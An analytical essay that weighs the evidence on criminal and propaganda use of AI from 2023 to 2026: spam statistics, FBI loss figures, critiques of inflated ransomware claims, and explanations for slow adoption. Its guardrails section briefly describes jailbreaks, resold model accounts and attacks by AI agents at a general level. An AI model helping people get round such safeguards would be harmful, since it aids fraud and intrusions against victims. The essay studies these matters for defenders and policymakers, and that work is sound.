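Fact-checkers' archives are one of the few large collections of misinformation that people actually shared. For *AMMeBa*, a survey led by Google researchers (Dufour et al., 2024), human raters classified the images in claims that fact-checkers had examined. AI-generated images became common only in 2023, well after the press had started to cover them heavily. When data collection ended that November, simpler methods still accounted for most cases, typically a real image with a false description, such as an old photograph of a flood presented as current.

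Fact-checkers choose what to check, so their archives aren't a random sample. They may favour AI fakes because these are newsworthy, or miss those that nobody recognises. Dufour and colleagues concentrated on images, so their survey provides little evidence about text. Machine-written text would be harder to count because a false paragraph looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, while an AI-generated image may contain a visible mistake.

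In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, which the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For each of the others, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the supply of convincing fakes doesn't limit political misinformation.

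The 78 cases are the ones that journalists noticed, so they can't show what share of election misinformation used AI. The argument about cost doesn't depend on that share, but it is stronger for a single fake than for a large campaign, because a few hundred dollars per fake becomes a large expense over a thousand fakes.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. The company had an interest in reporting a low number, and its fact-checkers could count only the AI content they recognised. Image and video generators have improved a great deal since then, so none of these figures is a good guide to the 2026 US midterms.

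*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how AI affected a real propaganda operation. It examined a news site with links to Russia that mostly copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with OpenAI's models. Afterwards the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

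The site's earlier output provides a baseline, which fact-check archives and lists of deepfakes lack. But the study covers only one site, and its operators may have gained money or staff at the same time. The study measured what the site published, not how many people it convinced. Its results fit the survey experiments with GPT-3, in which the model reduced the work of producing propaganda without making it more persuasive.

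### Spam and targeted fraud

Email is easier to study because security companies keep large archives of malicious messages, including many from before ChatGPT. In 2025, the security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University published an analysis of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They treated the emails from before ChatGPT's release as human-written, which let them train detectors and check how often these mistook human writing for AI. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

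Spam is unsolicited bulk email that often advertises dubious products, and most of it earns its sender nothing. Business email compromise is a targeted fraud in which the sender poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee for a payment. The difference matters because a small number of targeted messages can cause very large losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2024, or about $129,000 per complaint.

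The 51% is a share of the emails Barracuda had already identified as spam, not of all email or of the spam that got past the company's filters. A detector also can't distinguish an email a model wrote from scratch from one that a spammer wrote and then asked a model to translate or correct. Fraudulent payment requests are often very short, which gives a detector less text to analyze, so the 14% could be too low.

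The 2025 edition of Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much lower figure than Barracuda's. The share of malicious emails containing machine-written text rose from around 5% to 10% in two years, according to DomainTools, which contributed to the report. The figures probably differ partly because they are based on different kinds of email and different detectors.

False alarms also distort low percentages much more than high ones. If Verizon's data came from a detector like the one in the example, a reading of 5% would be consistent with no AI-written emails, and a reading of 10% would mean a true share of about 6%. The same correction would only raise Barracuda's 51% to 54%. The evidence that AI now writes a lot of spam is therefore fairly strong, but a measured rise from 5% to 10% is consistent with almost any rate of growth in the true share.

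The security company Mimecast, summarising the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, writes that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled from previous years. The share would now be about 20% if this is a further doubling, or still about 10% if Mimecast is describing the same rise as the 2025 edition.

### Attackers who use AI badly

Counting AI-written emails doesn't show whether they work. *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published by the email security vendor Proofpoint on 4 December 2026, describes the reality as "much sloppier" than the hype about AI making attackers better at deceiving people.

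*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Selena Larson, a researcher at the company, gave at a conference in November. TA4903, a group that specialises in phishing and business email compromise, used to impersonate US government bodies with sophisticated messages. After it adopted AI, its emails often didn't match their subject lines or attachments, and some had no text at all. Its AI-coded phishing websites also began to look alike, which makes them easier to spot.

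Larson also described malware that didn't work as described in its comments. In August 2026, attackers used language models to write an exploit combining three browser flaws, based on the notes published with the software updates. The exploit often malfunctioned and was so noisy that defenders could easily identify it. Larson thinks perfect spelling can also make an email less believable, because real people make mistakes.

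These examples show that adopting AI can make an offender less effective, but not how often. Proofpoint most easily recognises AI use when something has gone wrong, such as a blank email or a comment that contradicts the code. A competent criminal's AI-written email would look like any other competent email. Larson's examples would therefore be easy to find even if most offenders used AI well.

The company has also published contrary accounts. In a survey of 953 security professionals in March and April, Proofpoint (2026) found that 65% of organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attacks more effective. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports that in October the company described AI-written phishing and business email compromise without the familiar warning signs, and presented its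 own method for detecting them.

These accounts are compatible if some attackers use AI well and others badly. Still, Coker quotes Larson as calling the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", and Proofpoint's July announcement of the survey comes close to making that claim. The researchers' account deserves more weight because they examined attacks directly and because an email security company has less to gain from saying that attackers are making more mistakes.

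### Crime before and after ChatGPT

If AI had transformed cybercrime, the effects might appear in crime figures even if nobody could tell which crimes involved it. The best-known American series, from the FBI's complaint centre, includes online fraud of all kinds as well as hacking.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467,000 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2020 | 792,000 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
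| 2021 | 847,000 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | 801,000 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | 880,000 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | 860,000 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | 1,009,000 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Reported losses nearly tripled in the three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and doubled in the three years after, so the later increase is not clear evidence of an effect of AI. The number of complaints hardly changed between 2021 and 2024.

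AI may have added to losses even though their growth slowed. The pandemic moved much of life online in 2020, and a boom in cryptocurrency created new opportunities for investment fraud, so losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI. The figures show no sudden jump in 2023 that only AI could explain.

The FBI first counted complaints involving AI separately in its report for 2025. There were about 22,000, roughly 2% of all complaints, with losses of around $900 million, roughly 4% of all losses. A victim is more likely to notice a cloned voice or a fake video than an AI-written email, so the true share could be much higher. But the $900 million is the total loss in these cases, including money the offenders might have stolen without AI.

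Europol, the EU's police agency, said in its March 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI makes criminal operations faster and easier to expand, but it did not estimate how many offences involve AI.

Comparisons of figures from before and after ChatGPT's release can also change meaning as people repeat them. In October 2023, the security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the release. This figure covered phishing emails in general, but *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), which cites SlashNext's report, describes an increase of over 1,000% in "AI-generated phishing emails".

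The FBI did not see a similar rise in complaints of phishing and related impersonation, receiving about 300,000 in 2022 and 299,000 in 2023. Filters may have stopped most of the extra emails that SlashNext counted, or the company may have started monitoring more inboxes. Either way, the number of emails a vendor detects is a poor measure of crime.

### The paper behind "80% of ransomware attacks"

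Siegel and colleagues are better known for claiming that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Their working paper, dated April 2025, attributes 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the four researchers worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells risk-management software.

They decided which groups used AI, then counted every attack by those groups as involving AI, without examining individual attacks for signs of it. Their tables let readers reconstruct the calculation.

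| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Among the "AI-enabled" groups counted |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The total of 2,811 "recorded ransomware events" is exactly the number of attacks by these ten groups in 2024, so it seems to leave out every other ransomware group. If the others had carried out a hypothetical 2,500 attacks without AI, the share would have been 43%. The paper also gives the period as 2023–2024, but LockBit alone carried out another 1,151 attacks in 2023.

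The "80%" refers to eight of ten groups. It isn't clear why Play and Medusa aren't among the eight, because the table of all ten lists both as "AI associated". Including them would have made the figure 100%.

The evidence about the individual groups is weak too. For LockBit, the largest, the paper cites a general government advisory about the group. For Akira, it cites a web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025, though the attacks it counts happened in 2024. For Funksec, it cites a security company's report specifically about the group's use of AI. Counting only Funksec's attacks would make the share 2.6%, and there would still be no evidence that AI helped with all of them.

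Siegel and colleagues also use "AI" for almost any automated feature. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks that spread by themselves, but both date from 2017 and spread using ordinary code. They also count choosing valuable files, changing code to avoid antivirus software and setting ransoms according to a victim's income as signs of AI, though criminals did all of this before ChatGPT.

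MIT Sloan withdrew its paper on AI-driven ransomware after security researchers ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. In a reply included in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, one critic, Kevin Beaumont, argued that companies that respond to attacks still see attackers get in by familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords or targeting devices missing security updates.

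Beaumont's evidence is good reason to doubt that AI had given ransomware groups new ways to break in. It is less decisive about whether they used AI at all, because an investigator will record a stolen password the same way even if the criminal used a chatbot to write the message used to steal it.

### What the 84% counted

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a similar number from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for login and identity systems. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the respondents as 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations with at least one successful ransomware attack.

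The headline of the CBS News story refers to attacks, but its first sentence refers to 84% of surveyed victims. The share of victims and the share of attacks can be very different, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If ten companies each had four attacks and AI played a part in one of the four, all ten would report an AI-linked attack, but only 25% of the attacks would have involved AI. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* also switches from victims to attacks when it states that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way".

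The phrase "in some way" is broad. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said their own AI agents or systems had been exploited by attackers. These figures add up to 84%, so the headline number is probably their sum, though the match could be a coincidence.

If the total was the sum of the two groups, fewer than half of the victims reported that attackers had used AI as a tool. In the larger group, attackers abused the victims' own AI systems, which they could have done without using a language model. The Binance theft is ambiguous in the same way, because the AI tool belonged to the victim.

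Even the 40% depends on what the respondents believed, and they may have assumed that a fluent email or a fast attack involved AI. An "AI-based" attack could also mean anything from an agent breaking into the network to a chatbot translating one email. The survey shows only that many security staff think AI has become part of ransomware.

Unlike Siegel and colleagues, Semperis asked people about attacks they had experienced, so its survey could in principle have detected differences between attacks by the same group. Neither method included a check on how often the label was wrong.

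The figure was much lower in IBM's survey of breached organisations, where more than one in four reported AI-generated attacks (IBM, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, 2026). The survey covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (ASIS International, *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*). It included all kinds of breaches, not just ransomware. The gap between 25% and 84% is probably due as much to the questions and the choice of respondents as to what the attackers did.

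### Growth rates from security companies

Growth rates are safer than shares if the bias is the same in both years, because it then cancels out. The bias is seldom that consistent when companies are learning to recognise something new.

CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. Palmer (2026), *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, described this as a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks". The two phrases mean different things, because an adversary that has used AI once may carry out many attacks without it.

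CrowdStrike's reported 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries may combine more attacks, more adoption of AI and more discovery of existing use, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. If CrowdStrike knows that three use AI in the first year and learns about three more in the second, its count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries would double from 300 to 600, even though the total number of attacks stayed the same.

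CrowdStrike found that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods, such as writing phishing emails in several languages. One Russian state group built malware that sends requests to a language model, but CrowdStrike did not find it meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

Fortinet, another security company, reported a 389% rise in ransomware victims. The summary in OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026) attributes the rise to tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but the summary is AI-generated, so the causal claim may not be Fortinet's. The claim would be surprising if true, because criminal chatbots performed poorly when researchers tested them.

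Malwarebytes, a competitor, put the rise in ransomware attacks in 2025 at 8%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). A 389% rise means nearly five times as many victims, so the two companies can't have been measuring the same thing. Malwarebytes also said that intrusions with a person at the keyboard still dominated, though the first confirmed cases of AI-coordinated attacks occurred in 2025.

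IBM reported a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks. If this refers to the share of organisations reporting them, that share grew from about 16% to 25%. In a sample of 602 organisations, the increase is probably too large to be chance, but it could reflect greater suspicion of AI among respondents.

Verizon's 2026 report has a far larger base, with more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. It also states that the median attacker had researched or used generative AI for 15 attack techniques. That figure draws on Anthropic's analysis of known misuse, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Everyone in that analysis had used AI, so the figure does not describe the median attacker in the breaches Verizon counted.

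Another Verizon figure doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, a 55% increase on the previous edition, which implies an earlier share of about 20%. Faster exploit writing with AI would raise this share, but so would serious flaws in a few widely used products, or better protection against stolen passwords, which would leave other methods with a larger share of breaches.

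Measures of ransomware victims' losses are mixed. In Semperis surveys, the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware and found that the median payment had fallen to $769,000, while the average cost of recovery had risen by 11%. Ransomware remains expensive, but criminals' use of AI has not made victims more likely to pay.

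## Why capability and criminal use diverged

For several years, offenders did little with language models that could write phishing emails and malware. There are at least six possible explanations. More than one can be true, but each leads to different expectations about who adopts AI, when, and for what.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Offenders hid their use | Later investigations keep turning up earlier cases |
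| Ready-made scripts and cheap labour already did the job | Offenders adopt AI mainly where nothing cheap was on sale |
| Models helped skilled people more than beginners | Skilled groups adopt first, and beginners follow once the tools need less supervision |
| Guardrails and account bans added friction | Use shifts to unguarded models and resold accounts, and grows as these improve |
| Writing text or code was not the limiting step | AI use rises without a matching rise in losses |
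| Adoption simply lagged | Use rises with time, even if nothing else changes |

### How a criminal business grows

Several of these explanations depend on what a criminal business needs besides text and code. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and examines what allows each crime to start, what helps it grow and what eventually stops it. Hughes and colleagues summarise the framework in six stages. The example after each stage comes from an invented scam in which a gang advertises flats that don't exist and collects deposits.

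1. Preconditions make the crime possible. People are used to renting flats online.
2. Barriers to entry keep some offenders out. The gang needs someone who can write convincing messages in the victims' language.
3. Pathways to scale let the business grow. The gang can advertise in more cities.
4. Bottlenecks slow it down. The gang runs short of bank accounts that can receive deposits.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective. Property websites are slow to remove the false adverts.
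6. Saturation sets a limit. Rival gangs post so many false adverts that renters stop trusting them.

A language model could lower the barrier to entry and help the gang advertise more widely. It helps much less with the bank accounts, and it could saturate the market sooner by helping the gang's rivals too.

### When cheaper writing pays

The gang's monthly profit is the money it keeps from victims, minus the cost of finding and persuading people:

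profit = (people contacted × success rate × take per victim × share kept) − (people contacted × cost per person)

Suppose the gang exchanges messages with 1,000 people a month and 2% of them pay a $500 deposit. The accomplices who move the money take 30%. Advertising costs $1 per person contacted, and a worker's time writing messages costs 50 cents. With these invented numbers, the profit is:

(1,000 × 0.02 × $500 × 0.7) − (1,000 × $1.50) = $5,500

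A language model then cuts the cost of writing to five cents per person.

| Situation | People contacted | Deposits collected | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker writes, one language | 1,000 | 20 | $5,500 |
| A model writes equally well | 1,000 | 20 | $5,950 |
| The model persuades 3%, but the accounts can take only 20 payments | 1,000 | 20 | $5,950 |
| The model persuades 3%, with enough accounts | 1,000 | 30 | $9,450 |
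| The model writes in six languages at the original 2%, but the accounts can take only 20 payments | 6,000 | 20 | $700 |
| The model writes in six languages at 2%, with enough accounts | 6,000 | 120 | $35,700 |

Cheaper writing alone raises the gang's profit by 8%. A more persuasive model adds no profit if the gang can't collect the extra deposits. Expanding into six languages multiplies the profit by more than six if the gang has enough accounts to receive the money. Without enough accounts, the expansion eliminates nearly all the profit, because the gang pays to contact thousands of people whose money it can't receive.

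The gang could also have hired writers for the five new languages. At 50 cents per person it would still have made $33,000, so most of the gain comes from reaching more people rather than from cheaper text. But the gang would have had to find and trust a fluent accomplice for each language. Hughes and colleagues note that shared languages strongly shape criminal markets, and suggest that better translation could give offenders new victims, customers and workers.

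Language models may save scammers more work in the conversation with a victim than in the first message. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley points out that scammers lose time to false positives, people who reply but never pay. Because of these false positives, in Herley's analysis, a tenfold fall in potential victims' share of the population can mean that the scammer finds a thousand times fewer of them. A far-fetched story about West African riches helps because it puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

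The gang keeps $350 from each victim of the rental scam after paying its accomplices. Excluding advertising costs, a 50-cent conversation breaks even if one person in 700 eventually sends a deposit, and a five-cent conversation if one in 7,000 does. A scammer with a cheap chatbot could therefore afford to use a more believable story that attracts many more doubters. This goes beyond Herley's argument, but it suggests that models would matter most in scams where workers spend most of their time talking, such as romance-baiting.

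### Hidden use

Some criminal use of AI may be hidden, because successful offenders have good reasons to keep quiet and observers can't see much of what offenders do. Some discoveries support this. In August 2025, while the open forums showed little success with AI hacking, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. Barracuda and Columbia University estimated that AI was writing about half of spam by April that year, which was easy to miss without a way to measure it.

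Hidden use is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of AI-assisted break-ins. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, argue that almost everyone involved in cybercrime has an incentive to make it sound more serious or complex than it was. Offenders want to look competent, victims want to look blameless, the police want to explain why they haven't caught anyone, and security companies want to sell products. After a break-in at the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company said criminals' attacks were becoming increasingly sophisticated, but the culprits were teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born.

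Victims and investigators who found signs of an AI attack in 2023 or 2024 would probably have reported them, because an attack by AI would have been an even better excuse. They could have missed the signs, but Miessler's list, which he compiled in late 2026, still has no attack from those two years that AI carried out even in part.

### Scripts, cheap labour and marginal risk

Offenders could already buy most of what a chatbot offered. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online criminal markets, notes that buying in services this way lowers the barriers to entry. Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who set up a fake gift-voucher website in 2020 and bought Google adverts to place it above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week without a language model, though one could have helped him write the website. The police found that he also had 197 PayPal accounts, which had received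 a total of £323,000.

This explanation fits how offenders used AI. They used it to fill websites with articles, a task that requires new text for every page. They largely ignored it for malware, since tested scripts were already circulating.

This explanation fits less well where labour is cheap but unreliable. *Crime is boring* describes cybercrime as an industry that depends on tedious maintenance, and finds that the boredom leads to burnout and to services shutting down. An agent that could do this maintenance reliably would be worth more to a criminal business than a better phishing email. Forum members barely discussed such agents until 2026.

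*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method for comparing a model's risks with those of existing tools. The method, developed for open-weight models, assesses marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what society already faces from older technology or other models. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely offenders, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions.

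Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One incomplete study was Hazell's, on spear phishing. Hazell identified the threat clearly but said little about how well email filters would stop the messages and didn't examine whether writing them was already cheap. These omissions don't make Hazell's results wrong, but the results can't show by themselves that open-weight models increase the risk. Later trials filled some of the gap by comparing AI-written emails with human ones.

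Comparing models with existing tools doesn't always support the sceptics' view. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Although photo-editing software could already produce such images, image models let people without editing skills make them of anyone they chose.

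*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't show how much harm a model could cause later, since users can train it further and remove its protections.

### Skill

Forum members who could already program got the most from language models because they knew what to ask for and could find the models' mistakes. Even their gains may have been smaller than they thought. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more productive but took 19% longer to finish their tasks with them.

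Beginners also wanted company and a sense of belonging to a hacker community, which a chatbot couldn't supply. According to Hughes and colleagues, new forum members valued these as much as the knowledge. Even a chatbot that taught hacking well might therefore not have replaced the forum.

The early adopters of AI for intrusions included state hackers with training and time, which fits the skill explanation. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that in 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, still linked the growing risk to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

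But this protection is only temporary. Collier and Clayton write that very few people can keep inventing new attack methods, and most other offenders use what those people build. An agent system can package expert knowledge for beginners, much as attack scripts did.

### Guardrails

Guardrails can slow crime down even if people sometimes get past them. A jailbreak that works once is enough to get a single answer, but selling a service requires one that works every day, and by late 2024 few lasted more than a week. Hughes and colleagues compare the effect to "whack-a-mole" enforcement, which raises offenders' costs and stops them from building anything large, though it can look useless because they keep coming back. Cost was also an obstacle, as many forum members quickly reached their usage limits and looked for cheap premium access.

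Guardrails on the best models and the poor quality of the alternatives together explain the low criminal use better than either does alone. The main objection to the guardrail explanation is that uncensored models were available all along. But for most of this period they were slower and gave worse answers than the leading models, so offenders could seldom get a model that was both good and unrestricted.

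Hughes and colleagues propose measuring the effect of guardrails over time by tracking what sellers charge for fake nude images. A falling price would suggest that the guardrails had weakened, although more competition between sellers would also lower it.

### Work that isn't writing or coding

Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercrime as an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and the people who protect them. Many work in groups that resemble companies, and only the coders mainly write code. Collier and Clayton likewise find that most people in cybercrime develop small-business skills, such as marketing and dealing with customers.

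If this explanation is right, offenders could use AI widely without stealing much more. The evidence is consistent with this explanation. Losses reported to the FBI grew no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, and people on Dread hardly mentioned AI when discussing money laundering. But neither is a strong test, because other things also affect losses and launderers may not discuss their tools in public.

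The explanation applies much better to fraud than to spying, because spies don't need a bank account to receive the documents they copy. This may be one reason the most extensive use of AI that Anthropic reported in 2025 was in an espionage campaign, though state hackers also have more skill and money than most criminals.

### Demand for misinformation

Propagandists face a similar limit, because writing a false story doesn't create readers for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in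 more corrupt countries. Producing more misinformation would therefore increase consumption only if many people were looking for it and couldn't find enough.

Some researchers argue that better writing would do little to help misinformation spread, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. They add that AI can also improve reliable news, so misinformation would gain the advantage only if its appeal increased 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

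Distributing personalised messages costs more than writing them. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar criticism of a 2023 study by Musser, which estimated how much propagandists would save on writing but left out the probably larger cost of maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderation. Simon and Altay later applied the demand argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*, and again called the fears overblown.

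Newer experiments have weakened this argument's claims about persuasion. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered it unproven that AI would write more persuasive personalised content, and set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots could form relationships with people. AI has since been more persuasive than champion debaters, and a small experiment has shown that people can come to trust a chatbot they believe is human. The point about reaching people has held up better. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, covert persuasion had almost no effect, partly because the subject seldom came up.

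The three researchers acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Their argument also applies best to the average reader. A government that pays for propaganda doesn't need public demand for it, and may be satisfied with hardening the views of a few partisans.

### Lag

New technology spreads slowly through lawful businesses too. Hughes and colleagues describe how companies experiment with it, adapt it to their own work and often fail. They expect criminals to find this harder, because criminals have no outside investors, no institutions to protect a new venture from its rivals, and poor ways of sharing what they learn. A gang that must fund experiments from its own profits has good reason to stick with a method that works.

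The lag explanation is worth little without a timetable, because "not yet" can explain any absence of use. Forum members started using Claude for coding when ordinary programmers did, which suggests they weren't especially slow to adopt a tool that suited them.

A more convincing explanation is that offenders were waiting for tools good enough to be worth using. In 2023, Auto-GPT couldn't produce any malware when given a general goal. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The five months between the report and the rise aren't an exact measure of the delay, because the attackers the NCSC described were often using cheaper models than the one AISI tested.

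### What the attacks of 2026 changed

In the autumn attacks that the NCSC described, attackers combined agent systems with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, as the guardrail explanation predicted. Nobody can ban a person from using a model they have downloaded, and a reseller can hide the real customer from the AI company. The attacks also fit the explanation that criminal use lagged behind capability until someone combined the tools in a form that others could copy.

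Attackers could still get ready-made scripts in September, so the scripts can't explain why they changed their methods. The agents' tools weren't new, but according to Martin, the NCSC credited agent systems with "an uplift in capability". An agent may run the same scanner as a person, but it can search everything, keep going cheaply and, unlike a script, adjust after each failure.

The attacks also undermine the 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had said that this judgement assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. In 2026, exploit_agent ran partly on models on its operators' own machines. The same year, David Chismon of the NCSC warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences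 weren't yet mature enough to rely on.

The limiting-step explanation has held up better, at least for theft. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which suggests that AI sped up existing kinds of crime rather than creating new ones. Hidden use may explain part of the recorded rise, but it fits less well with how noisy the agents were.

### Sceptics and those who expect faster change

Sceptics can reply that people now call attacks "AI-driven" where they used to call them "sophisticated". Collier and Clayton cite a 2011 British government statement that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice could avoid. Fifteen years later, the NCSC made a similar point about attacks by AI agents. On this view, organisations need to fix the same faults as before, and more break-ins won't necessarily mean more stolen money. Hughes and colleagues summed up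 their advice to industry, policymakers and the police as "don't panic", though they allowed that a major innovation could change the situation in 2026.

Others see the same weaknesses as a reason to expect faster change. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, faults that organisations had previously tolerated. Many of those organisations may have escaped attack only because no attacker had time for them. Old faults still matter if most organisations have some. Hughes and colleagues also expect new criminal markets to appear if lawful companies manage to automate whole jobs with agents, because the same tools could run a criminal business.

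The disagreement is largely about what had protected weaker targets. If attackers simply lacked the time to go after them, small organisations that were rarely attacked before should now suffer many more break-ins and larger losses. The other view is that criminals struggled to turn access into money, which would mean agents will find many more ways in than criminals can profit from. Evidence from autumn 2026 favours the first view for break-ins, but no loss figures yet exist that could settle the question for theft.
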